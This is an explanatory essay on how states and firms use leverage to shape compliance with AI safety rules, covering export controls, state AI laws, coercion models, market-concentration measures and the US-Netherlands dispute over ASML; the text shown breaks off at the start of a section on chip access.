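# Leverage and compliance with AI safety rules: how states and firms influence what others do

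## What leverage, power and compliance mean in AI safety

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security risks, used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology can go to certain places, people or uses. The White House also reportedly pressed another company, OpenAI, to limit the release of its next model. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*.

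Leverage is the ability to change another actor's choice by making one option less or more attractive. The Commerce Department had leverage over Anthropic because Anthropic could have kept its models available only by defying export law. The actor that applies the pressure is the sender, and the actor whose behaviour it wants to change is the target. Compliance is behaviour that matches what a rule or promise requires, whatever the reason. A company that files an incident report on time complies with a reporting law, whether from conviction, habit or fear of a fine.

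Governments and AI developers are both senders and targets. Governments grant or refuse chips, market access and contracts. Developers can withhold a model, lobby, threaten to move elsewhere, or make a public promise and challenge rivals to match it. Senders use much of this pressure for trade, military or competitive ends. It concerns AI safety only when the behaviour they demand is part of an AI safety regime, which is a set of laws, agreements, standards or public promises meant to limit harm from advanced AI, along with any bodies that apply them. The June episode is a borderline case because the sender used export law, cited national security and demanded a halt in access, which may or may not have made anyone safer.

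### Relational and structural power

Most writers on power start from a definition that the American political scientist Robert Dahl published in *The Concept of Power* in 1957. A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". Dahl measured the amount of A's power over B in a given matter as the probability that B does the thing when A acts, minus the probability that B does it when A does nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance a developer would delay a model anyway and that government pressure raises the chance to 80%. The government's power over the developer in this matter is then 50 percentage points. It would be zero if the developer had already decided to delay.

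An older definition, from the sociologist Max Weber, stresses resistance. Power is the chance of people to "realize their own will in a social action even against the resistance" of others, as quoted in Who Rules America's *Studying Power*. Dahl's formula does not require resistance, so it covers rewards as well as threats. A developer that gladly accepts a subsidy in return for outside testing has still changed its conduct because of the sender.

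Dahl described relational power, which means getting a particular actor to do something it would not otherwise do, by threat, reward or persuasion. The order to Anthropic fits this definition closely because it has an identifiable sender and target and concerns a specific act.

Susan Strange, a British political economist, thought this kind of power mattered less than structural power, the power to set the framework within which others choose, including the technologies, markets and rules they depend on. In the 1980s, many of her colleagues argued that American dominance was in decline. She distrusted the static indicators behind such claims and pointed to the US technology sector, US strength in services and the position of the dollar, all of which let the United States shape the terms on which others did business.

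In *States and Markets* (1988) Strange located structural power in four structures, and each has a counterpart in AI.

- **Security** concerns who provides protection, and with it who decides what counts as a threat. The United States keeps a list of countries under an arms embargo, China among them. Since November 2026 that list has also helped determine which companies' heavy use of a data centre, anywhere in the world, triggers a US licence requirement for the chips inside it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the mechanism.
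- **Production** concerns who makes what, and on what terms. Developers across the world plan their models around processors that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures.
- **Finance** concerns access to credit, which Strange considered the most overlooked channel of power. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, puts it at the head of a chain in which finance enables infrastructure, infrastructure conditions capability, and capability makes productivity gains possible without guaranteeing them. On that account, investors who choose which data centres to fund also narrow the field of companies that can train a leading model. Herrera offers the chain as a conceptual framework for others to test, with no data behind it yet.
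- **Knowledge** concerns who controls the accepted ways of interpreting the world. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, hold much of the relevant technical expertise, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes in a study of California's AI law. Regulators therefore often have to begin from a company's own account of how dangerous its model is.

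Structural power can work without anyone issuing an order. A start-up that cannot get enough chips never plans a large model, even if no official has heard of the company. Senders can also convert structural power into relational power. The United States does this when it uses licensing to turn its position in chip production into demands on particular firms. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this kind of move weaponized interdependence.

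### What the two-way division leaves out

International relations scholars Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall found it too coarse to divide power into two types. They define power as the production, through social relations, of effects that shape actors' ability to determine their own circumstances. They distinguish four types by asking whether power works through what actors do to one another or through the relations that make them the actors they are, and whether the connection between them is direct or diffuse.

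| Type | How it works | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | One actor directly controls what another does | The Commerce Department makes Anthropic suspend access |
| Institutional | An actor affects others at a distance, through the rules and procedures of some body | A few states write AI principles that later become the reference point for everyone |
| Structural | Linked positions give their occupants unequal capacities and interests | A cloud company and the developer that depends on it for computing |
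| Productive | Shared categories and ways of speaking settle what people regard as normal, possible or dangerous | Officials and companies come to treat a summit on AI as a forum for investment |

Compulsory power is close to Dahl's idea. "Structural" has a narrower meaning here than in Strange, who would have put much of the table under that word. Her usage does not separate owning something others need from taking part in writing the rules, and that difference matters to anyone planning to apply pressure. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026) cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven wealthy states of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred states were party to none. The G7 states had influence because they took part in these initiatives, and they did not have to threaten the hundred or cut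 off their supplies.

Productive power is even harder to fit into the two-way scheme. Chesterman recalls that the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, launched safety institutes on several continents. Two years later, the British and American institutes had new names, and the 2025 summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its name. Many attendees said it was more like a trade show. It is hard to identify a sender or a target in that change, but it altered what a government could ask for at such a meeting without seeming out of place.

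Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, cover similar ground with three terms: instrumental power (direct influence, as in lobbying), structural power (an advantageous position) and discursive power (influence over what others want and how they see themselves). They expect actors to use all three together. They note that researchers can track corporate spending or anticompetitive practices, but may find it difficult to capture a company's influence on people's preferences and identity. A study that counts only threats and payments will tend to miss this influence.

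Some of this disagreement is about how broadly to define power. Barnett and Duvall exclude persuasion, because someone who changes their mind in response to new information does so freely. In practice, persuasion is hard to separate from power. A developer that shows a government alarming test results may be informing it, steering it towards rules that burden rivals, or both. Dahl's defenders deny that his abstract definition ever excluded control over the agenda or over people's desires. The broader typologies are still useful as a checklist for finding influence that leaves no record of an order or threat.

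### Who holds which resources

Leverage draws on three kinds of resources, which are spread very unevenly among states and firms. Economic resources are the goods, money and markets that others need. Institutional resources are legal authority and a place in the bodies that write or apply rules. Normative resources are reputation, expertise, shared standards and public promises that make some conduct look acceptable and other conduct damaging to those who engage in it.

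Firms get leverage from controlling chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain that few actors control and others cannot soon replace. Chesterman finds the most important ones in computing hardware, cloud services, model development and deployment, all concentrated in a few companies in a few jurisdictions. Chip designers and makers have the clearest economic leverage. Nvidia has also tried to shape norms. Srivastava and Bullock describe how it promotes "sovereign AI", a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce, and how it regards its own chips as integral to that independence. Cloud firms control rented computing and are well placed to learn who is using it. Frontier developers decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it, and they combine that control with expertise and public promises. They are vulnerable because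 they depend on governments and on companies further up the supply chain.

In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) describe how companies and states influence each other. A company can threaten to relocate, keep its model's design secret or make an economy dependent on its industry. In Singapore, for example, technology accounted for 17.7% of GDP in 2024. A state can bring antitrust cases, require outside safety evaluations, or restrict access to chips and the electricity grid. It can also offer subsidies, research money and priority access to computing, and companies provide growth, surveillance tools and military technology in return. Singh and Reuel concentrate on great powers and acknowledge that they cannot always distinguish deliberate attempts to undermine a state from side effects. But they are right in their main correction, that a sender that subsidises a company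 while threatening it must account for both effects.

The United States has the widest range of leverage of any state, through export licences, legal authority over most of the leading firms, and its own purchasing. How much of this leverage it uses depends on who governs. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that also covered the trained parameters of certain closed models. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster reports.

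China has a large home market, authority over its own developers and a dominant share of the world's refining of rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need. But its developers' demand for advanced foreign chips makes the American controls effective. The European Union gets its leverage from its market and its laws, and is much weaker in infrastructure. In 2024 a French government commission, quoted by Srivastava and Bullock, warned that weak control of the technology "effectively implies a one-way dependence on other countries".

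Middle powers usually have one strong source of leverage or none. The Netherlands has the machines that print advanced chips. Malaysia and Singapore have become useful places to put data centres, but this has a drawback because the American rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for both, along with Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A middle power can also shape the agenda by hosting a summit, as India did when it emphasised impact and sharing benefits among nations at the AI summit.

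Chesterman complains that much writing on AI governance appeals to what "we" should do. Plenty of actors have power, but they have different kinds, and many have little reason to use it towards a common end.

### Compliance, pressure and lower risk

People who claim that pressure worked can easily confuse three facts: the target did what the rule requires, it did so because of the pressure, and harm became less likely. One can be true without the others.

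Compliance without pressure is common. In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that score credit or screen job applicants, less than a week before they were due to apply. In TechRadar's *Regulated industries are already ahead of the AI Act*, an executive of the AI hardware company SambaNova claimed that Europe's most sophisticated banks and hospitals were already moving in the direction of the Act. The executive has an interest in flattering such customers, so the claim is weak evidence. If it is right, though, those institutions will comply when the duties arrive, but little of their compliance will be due to the law, because in Dahl's terms the probability that they comply is nearly the same with the law as without it.

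A high compliance rate is weak evidence that a rule has changed what companies do. If a rule requires only what they already do, almost all of them will comply, but the rule will have changed nothing. A demanding rule may greatly change how half the companies it covers behave, even if the other half break it.

Compliance can also leave the danger unchanged. The US rule of November 2026 applies when a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides certain foreign companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing speed that US export rules use for their thresholds. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether regulators could count those sites together, and whether to separate the computing that serves these customers. An operator that rearranges its sites to stay below the threshold complies with the rule, but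 its customers may have as much computing as before.

Safety laws can also depend on thresholds. New York's RAISE Act requires a public safety framework only from developers whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company with revenue of $490 million does not have that duty, even if its model is just as dangerous. Publishing a framework also doesn't prove that the measures in it work. According to GovAI, California's law lets companies design their own risk management and gives government bodies the means to verify what they claim. It is quick to confirm that a company has published a framework, but the technical evidence needed to tell whether its safeguards reduce risk is still scarce.

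In the June 2026 episode, Anthropic did what the order required, almost certainly because of the order. The order's effect on risk is less clear. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary rule-making. When officials lift a restriction through informal talks, outsiders have little way of knowing whether or how the models changed.

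### What there is to comply with at the end of 2026

No central body makes AI safety rules for the world. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, called the arrangement a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them, and most of what it has produced globally is non-binding. Few binding rules apply to frontier developers. The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Companies that breach these duties can be fined. The binding safety rules in the United States are state laws, which the lawyer Jonathan Tam surveys in *United States*. Since January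 2026, California has required large developers to report critical incidents and publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they will test for and the safeguards they will apply. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Congress is considering bills on audits, testing before release and emergency shutdown, but has passed none. The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements, chiefly government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Company safety frameworks also began as voluntary promises, but state laws are now making developers publish them.

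Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting by the most advanced developers.

Chip export controls are absent from this map because they are national security law, not an AI safety regime. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that administers them. The stated aim of its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) was to protect US national security and help chip manufacturers follow the existing rules. BIS (2026) described the November 2026 rule as closing a way around restrictions on sensitive American technology. Under that rule, the need for a licence depends on where a customer or its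 ultimate parent has its headquarters and how much computing it receives, not on how carefully the customer tests its models. A data centre serving a Chinese developer faces the same requirement however careful that developer is, while a careless American company can qualify for an exemption in Malaysia because its parent is American.

The controls still matter a great deal to AI safety because they are the most used lever over who can build advanced AI. Many proposals would also tie them to safety, for instance by granting chips to buyers who accept testing or inspection. A shortage of chips may slow a developer down, which some people count as a gain in itself, but the developer has not agreed to any safeguard. Evidence that the controls restrict China's access to computing is therefore evidence of denial, and does not show whether a target would accept safety rules in exchange for supply.

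## Working out how much leverage an actor has

A developer that depends on another country for chips may accept safety rules to keep them, but only if refusing would leave it worse off. Economists who model coercion between states start from the same comparison, which Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) call the participation constraint in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*. A government or firm will agree to a demand it dislikes if that leaves it better off than refusing and being punished, and it will refuse any demand that goes further.

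A target can seldom be sure that the sender will act, so the test needs a probability. A threat works when

*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the target's estimate of the chance that the sender will carry out the threat, *L* is what the target would then lose, and *C* is what compliance would cost it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government threatens to cut off a developer's supply of chips unless it lets outside experts test a model for two months before release. The delay would cost the developer $40 million, and losing the chips would cost it $500 million. If the developer puts the chance of a cut-off at 10%, its expected loss from refusing is $50 million, so it complies. At 5%, the expected loss is $25 million, so it refuses, although it needs the chips just as much.

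This version of the test assumes that complying removes the danger. If the developer sees a 4% chance of losing the chips even after it complies, refusing raises the risk by only 6 percentage points, from 4% to 10%. The added expected loss is $30 million, less than the cost of the delay. So a sender that keeps adding demands, or cuts off buyers who did what it asked, makes its later threats less effective.

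Rewards belong in the same calculation. An offer of $15 million in free computing would reduce the net cost of compliance to $25 million, and the developer would agree again. Rewards also give the target less reason to reduce its dependence on the actor. Clayton and colleagues point out that firms move production home in advance when they expect threats to cut off trade, but that an offer of aid changes their plans less because they are no worse off if they refuse it.

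A sender can estimate its leverage step by step, though nobody will know the numbers exactly. It first names the behaviour it wants and lists what the target gets from the sender. It then estimates how much the target would lose if the sender withheld those things, how fast the target could find substitutes, and how much the sender itself would lose. Finally, it asks which side can escalate further.

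### Naming the behaviour and listing the dependencies

An actor can calculate its leverage only if its demand is specific, because the cost of compliance depends on the demand. A demand to "take safety seriously" is too vague for anyone to estimate that cost. If the demand is for two months of outside testing, a developer can estimate the cost, and both sides can tell whether the testing took place.

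The sender also has to decide whether to press a foreign firm or its government. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain why the firm can take less pressure to coerce. It weighs only its own losses, which may be far smaller than the value of the action to the sender. For example, a toolmaker that gives up a foreign customer loses the profit on those sales but does not count any strategic loss to its country. A sender that presses the government instead loses some of this advantage, but the government may be able to direct domestic firms that the sender cannot reach.

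Farrell and Newman's work on weaponized interdependence suggests looking for dependencies at the hubs of global networks. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs because everyone gains from using the same ones. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about whoever passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Western governments used the chokepoint effect when they removed Russian banks from SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. In AI, a government with authority over a large cloud company could use it to learn who is renting enough computing power to train an advanced model, and could then order the company to stop serving them.

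*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) fairly criticizes this account for leaving out the target's internal politics. The account explains why states at the hub have leverage, but treats the target's response as a result of its position in the network. Two equally dependent countries can respond differently if one has an election coming or a strong domestic chip lobby.

A planner can start a list of AI dependencies from the dataset in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched for public documents about 36 large model providers and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds, owns or works with whom. They collected more than 13,000 documents, dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The dataset leaves out private deals and is densest around the large model providers, so two organisations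 with no recorded link may still depend on each other.

A list of an actor's sources of leverage should include everything the actor could withdraw together. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026) attributes the power of dominant states to their ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. China's Belt and Road Initiative combines loans, infrastructure and manufactured goods, so a country that defaults on a loan risks losing all three. A government that controls a developer's access to chips, public contracts and the electricity grid could make a similar combined threat, and a study of chips alone would underestimate its leverage.

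### Estimating the target's loss

The economist Albert Hirschman founded the modern study of this problem with *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain power over its neighbours. He argued that trade can give one country power over another even when both enter it freely and both benefit, because one may benefit far more and find its partner much harder to replace. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), summarise his point as benefits that are mutual but not symmetrical.

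Hirschman also devised a measure of dependence, now called the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. It is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of AI production. Use of frontier models scored about 1,150 and cloud services 1,410. The fast memory that sits beside AI chips scored 4,174, the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors 8,100, and production of the metal gallium 9,804. The most advanced lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon, has one supplier and scores 10,000.

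These scores depend on who the sender is. Frontier model development scored only about 490 in 2025 when counted by company. The score passed 5,000 in the provisional figures for 2026 when counted by country, because nearly all of the companies are American or Chinese. A customer that has a dispute with one American developer can move to another, but that won't help if the US government is applying the pressure.

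Suppliers in a concentrated market have little leverage if buyers can easily do without the product. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *s*. If one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to another's, buyers cut their purchases from it by *s*% relative to the other. When *s* is high, the suppliers are nearly interchangeable, and as it falls towards 1, each becomes harder to replace.

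Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), use a standard result from trade theory to combine market share with substitution. Let *P* be the price of a basket of inputs from several suppliers. In a model where the elasticity is constant, *P* raised to the power (1 − *s*) is a sum with one term per supplier, and each supplier's share of the buyer's spending equals its share of that sum. If suppliers with a combined share *w* stop selling, a fraction (1 − *w*) of the sum remains. Undoing the power then gives the rise in the basket's price:

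new price ÷ old price = (1 − *w*)^(−1/(*s* − 1))

| Share of spending cut off (*w*) | Price multiplies by, if *s* = 2 | Price multiplies by, if *s* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2.1 |

When substitutes are poor, the last few points of market share add a lot of leverage. With *s* at 2, a sender that controls 95% of supply can cause three times the price rise of one that controls 85%. Even near-total control does only moderate damage when substitutes are good. Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 1.78 for financial services and 6 for other goods and services. At those values, losing 90% of foreign supply would multiply the price of the finance basket by about 19 and the price of the other basket by 1.6. This helps explain why the United States and its allies so often use financial sanctions.

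A small rival can greatly weaken a dominant supplier's power. A medium-sized country that can buy a tenth of its needs elsewhere may withstand much of the supplier's pressure. After seizing Crimea in 2014, Russia began building its own payment system and connecting to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this partly explains why the financial sanctions of 2022 had less effect than many expected.

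The target's loss depends on how much it spends on the basket as well as on the rise in the basket's price. Suppose a country spends 5% of its budget on some sector and a quarter of that on foreign inputs, and that the sender controls 95% of those inputs, with *s* at 2. In the simplest version of the model, the country divides its spending between sectors, and between home and foreign goods, in fixed proportions. The twentyfold rise in the basket's price then adds slightly less than 4% to the country's total input costs. With the returns to scale that Clayton and colleagues assume, its producers' profits would fall by about 14%, which is a serious loss but far smaller than the twentyfold price rise might suggest.

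There are good reasons not to apply this arithmetic mechanically to AI. The model assumes that buyers have time to reorganise their purchases, so it understates the damage in the first months. It also assumes that the target is too small to affect world prices, which is wrong for China. Akimitsu adds that some inputs make up a tiny part of a product's cost but cannot be left out. Even a large rise in the price of gallium would barely change the price of a chip that contains it. The manufacturer cannot make that chip without gallium, however, so spending shares are a poor measure of a gallium supplier's leverage.

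The leverage an actor gains by withholding an input that can be stockpiled or replaced depends on how many months the target can continue on its stocks, how many it needs to develop a substitute, and what it loses in between. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own producers, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. A developer with enough chips for its next two models may be able to wait out a cutoff that would stop a developer with none in reserve.

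### The sender's own loss and the room to escalate

Most threats would hurt the sender too if it carried them out. A country that stops exporting to a target has to find other buyers, often at a lower price, and its exporters will complain. The target can see this and will lower its estimate of *p*. Reputation can partly offset this, because a sender that threatens many targets over the years may accept a loss in one dispute so that the others keep believing its threats.

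Using companies as leverage in disputes can also do slower harm. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj warns that founders may avoid a country whose government forces its leading companies to take part in such disputes. A middle power with one valuable company could therefore discourage founders from starting the next one there.

The target may also be able to retaliate, so a sender should calculate leverage in both directions. *International Power* (2025), by the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang, measures a state's leverage by the share of the target's imports it supplies in each sector, giving more weight to sectors where trade responds little to price. The outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' dependence. If the two depend on each other heavily and equally, neither has much leverage, since each can hurt the other badly.

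An actor with an advantage in one sector may lose it if the dispute escalates. The target can increase pressure in the same supply chain or in another area, such as finance, energy or military protection. In 2025 China responded to American technology controls by sharply cutting exports of critical minerals. Teer (2025) concludes in *Tech War 2.0* that this forced Washington to bargain over controls it had called non-negotiable. An analyst who looked only at advanced chips would have missed China's ability to retaliate with minerals.

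### The Netherlands, the United States and ASML

The Dutch company ASML is a good test of this procedure because it has one of the strongest positions in any supply chain. If owning a chokepoint gives a middle power leverage, the Netherlands should have a lot of it. ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which chipmakers use for the most advanced chips. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines can still produce fairly advanced chips, and its only competitor in that market is the Japanese company Nikon.

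From 2022 to 2024 the United States pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling DUV immersion machines to China. Washington wanted to hold back China's production of advanced chips, not to make AI safer, and nobody asked the Chinese buyers to change how they developed or tested AI.

The main evidence about the talks comes from *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a preview of an unpublished paper by Dylan, a former head of policy work at the UK AI Security Institute. Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both governments and coded their answers, including whether the Dutch would have acted at the same time without American pressure. The interviews are valuable evidence about motives, which official documents rarely reveal. But they concern a single case, the post's text does not state how many people took part, and most of the quoted remarks come from Americans. Former officials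 may also remember their restraint as more deliberate than it was.

The technical thresholds in the dispute are for overlay, which measures how precisely a machine places one circuit pattern on top of the last (lower is better).

| Date | What happened | Machines or equipment covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports of its own chipmaking equipment | 11 types of American equipment |
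| January 2023 | President Biden raises the issue with Prime Minister Rutte; the two governments reach an unpublished deal | DUV immersion machines |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands imposes a licence requirement | Overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, including ASML's NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i |
| October 2023 | The US requires licences for less advanced machines bound for advanced chip production, if they have any American content | Overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres, including the NXT:1970i and 1980i |
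| September 2024 | The Netherlands takes over licensing of those machines | The same range |
| December 2024 | The US applies its foreign direct product rule | ASML machines re-exported from third countries |

The American measures of October 2023 and December 2024 use different legal mechanisms. US export law does not normally apply to a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. For these machines, the Commerce Department reduced that allowance to zero, so a single American component was enough to bring a machine under the law.

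Under the foreign direct product rule, a company needs a US licence if it makes a product using specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from them, and the product is going to a specified place, buyer or use. The rule applies even if the company is foreign and the product never enters the United States. Companies have a reason to comply because a company that ignores the rule risks losing American technology it cannot work without. ASML is heavily exposed because its subsidiary Cymer makes the EUV light source in San Diego, ASML has a large research site in Connecticut, and its machines contain chips that American companies designed.

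#### Did the Dutch have leverage?

The US had leverage over the Netherlands. Complying with American demands for export controls was expensive, since China accounted for 70% of ASML's sales of DUV immersion machines in 2024. Dutch policy towards China had also concentrated on reducing imports of sensitive goods, not on controlling exports. Dylan concludes that the Dutch would not have imposed the controls when they did without American pressure, and one former US official said the Netherlands acted because the United States was "forcing them to".

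The case that the Dutch had influence starts with the American export controls of October 2022. These hurt US toolmakers, Lam Research most of all, and addressed a Dutch complaint that American equipment was helping Chinese firms make up for their lack of EUV machines. Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, publicly called the October measures a "down payment" to show allies that America would bear some of the cost.

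The Dutch also gained time. Their controls came five months after the January deal, and in September 2023 they issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's total sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and its share of DUV immersion sales rose from 26% to 45%. The American rule of October 2023 was also somewhat useful to the Dutch government, because ministers could tell the Chinese government that the United States had left them no choice.

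The case against is stronger. The US would not have adopted the October 2022 controls unless it expected them to work against China, so they were at most partly a concession. The two governments had agreed the timetable for the January deal in advance, which makes the delay poor evidence of Dutch resistance. American officials objected when they learned how many machines ASML was shipping, and the Dutch revoked licences in January 2024. Most importantly, although one of the former US officials Dylan interviewed called the foreign direct product rule a "pistol on the table", none cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding it back.

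The US waited mainly because the Biden administration was committed to working with allies by consent. Some officials also worried that allies would design American parts out of their products, which would reduce US leverage in the long run. Several former officials regretted not pushing harder and sooner.

Dylan draws three conditions from the case. A middle power has real leverage only if:

1. it controls something that leading powers cannot easily replace;
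2. losing access would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power;
3. the middle power can withstand escalation, in the same supply chain or elsewhere, for long enough to matter.

The Netherlands has something irreplaceable in ASML's EUV machines, but it meets few of the other requirements for leverage. Withholding the machines could seriously hurt American chip companies, but it would also ruin ASML. The US could also respond through finance or security, where the Dutch depend on it heavily. Judging Dutch leverage by ASML's market share alone overstates it, because market share doesn't account for these consequences.

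Dylan's conclusion that ASML gives "little leverage in isolation" seems right if leverage means the threat to cut someone off. But the Americans were willing to wait and accept losses of their own to get voluntary Dutch cooperation, which gave The Hague something to bargain with. This bargaining power was fragile because it depended on one administration's preferences. In 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's executives that Washington believed one of the company's EUV machines might have reached China, which ASML denied. The Dutch sent a trade delegation to lobby against the MATCH Act, a pending American bill on the subject, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*. Their choice to start with lobbying suggests that they did not think they could safely threaten the US.

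Some writers are more optimistic about middle powers. Liu argues that ASML's machines could be used as a weapon to keep any country from obtaining advanced chips, and recommends coalitions of states that control different parts of the supply chain. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* argues that the US does not control the most important lever in the contest and that its erratic trade policy is leading allies to hedge. A coalition could make it harder for Washington to win by escalating, since it would have to punish several allies at once. But someone would have to persuade each member to accept its share of the losses, and the talks of 2022 to 2024 show no sign of that.

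The case also shows how weak assurances can reduce leverage. The Dutch had already stopped exports of EUV machines to China under American pressure in 2018. Sanne van der Lugt, a China expert, told Innovation Origins that the understanding at the time was that sales of the older DUV machines would be left alone. Four years later the US demanded limits on those too. A government that expects further demands will see less reason to agree to the first one.

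### How often economic pressure works

A planner can check an estimate for one case against the record of others. The best-known count is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. The second edition covers 115 episodes of sanctions from 1914 to 1990. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 for how far the sender achieved its aim and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. Forty episodes, about a third, scored 9 or more, which they counted as a success. The overall success rate was similar in a later edition with more cases, but it was about half when the sender wanted only a modest change of policy.

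In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of those 40 successes, which reduces the success rate to about 4%. He counted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand and no other explanation was more credible. In his reading, force or the threat of it had settled 18 of the cases, the target had never made the demanded concession in eight, six were trade disputes or otherwise outside the subject, and three were impossible to judge. Elliott replied that sanctions can contribute to a result without producing it alone. Both positions are reasonable. Pape's is more relevant to someone deciding whether to rely on economic pressure alone, and that of Hufbauer and his co-authors to someone adding it to other measures.

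Both counts can miss threats that succeed. If a threat is frightening enough, the target gives in before the sender acts, and researchers who collect cases of imposed sanctions may never find it. Daniel Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) makes this argument, and finds that many disputes ended at the threat stage and that these brought larger concessions than disputes in which the sender went on to impose sanctions. The Dutch controls of June 2023 fit this pattern, since Washington got them before it used its strongest legal power.

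In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner proposed an explanation for why states are keenest to sanction their adversaries but get more from sanctioning their allies. An adversary expects further conflict, so it worries that a concession today will weaken it in the next dispute and invite new demands. An ally has less reason to fear this. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from the canal after its ally, the US, threatened to withhold support for the pound.

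Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger used language models to analyse what companies told investors about tariffs, sanctions and export controls. Western firms largely reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China, while Chinese firms responded to chip controls by spending more on their own research. Companies may not have told investors about evasion, but the method does detect threats that never turned into sanctions.

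These rates apply only loosely to AI safety, because most of the historical cases involve states trying to stop wars, topple governments or change security policy. An allied government that asks a developer for outside testing wants something much smaller, so its chances should be better than one in three if the developer depends on that government. If a rival demanded that China stop training its most advanced models, the chances would probably be below one in three, because both sides regard those models as a source of national power and a concession would be hard to reverse.

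Allies' agreement can also weaken over time. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) studied CoCom, the committee through which the US and its partners restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Its list of controlled goods grew, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. They consider today's controls on China similarly porous, and they see China as a more capable target and conditions for cooperation as less favourable. The success rates measure how often targets gave way, but a safety rule requires targets to keep complying for years.

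## Refusing or granting chips and computing power

A government that controls the supply of advanced chips can refuse to sell them or sell them on conditions. Denial limits what a target can do, whatever it wants, while conditional access tries to change what the target chooses to do. Conditional access works only if the target gets chips when it complies and loses them when it stops.

Plain denial has no *C* in the test *p* × *L* > *C*, because the sender asks for nothing. Denial is still fairly easy to run, because officials can find out where a company has its headquarters much more easily than whether its safeguards work. It also makes sense against a target whose promises the sender would never believe.

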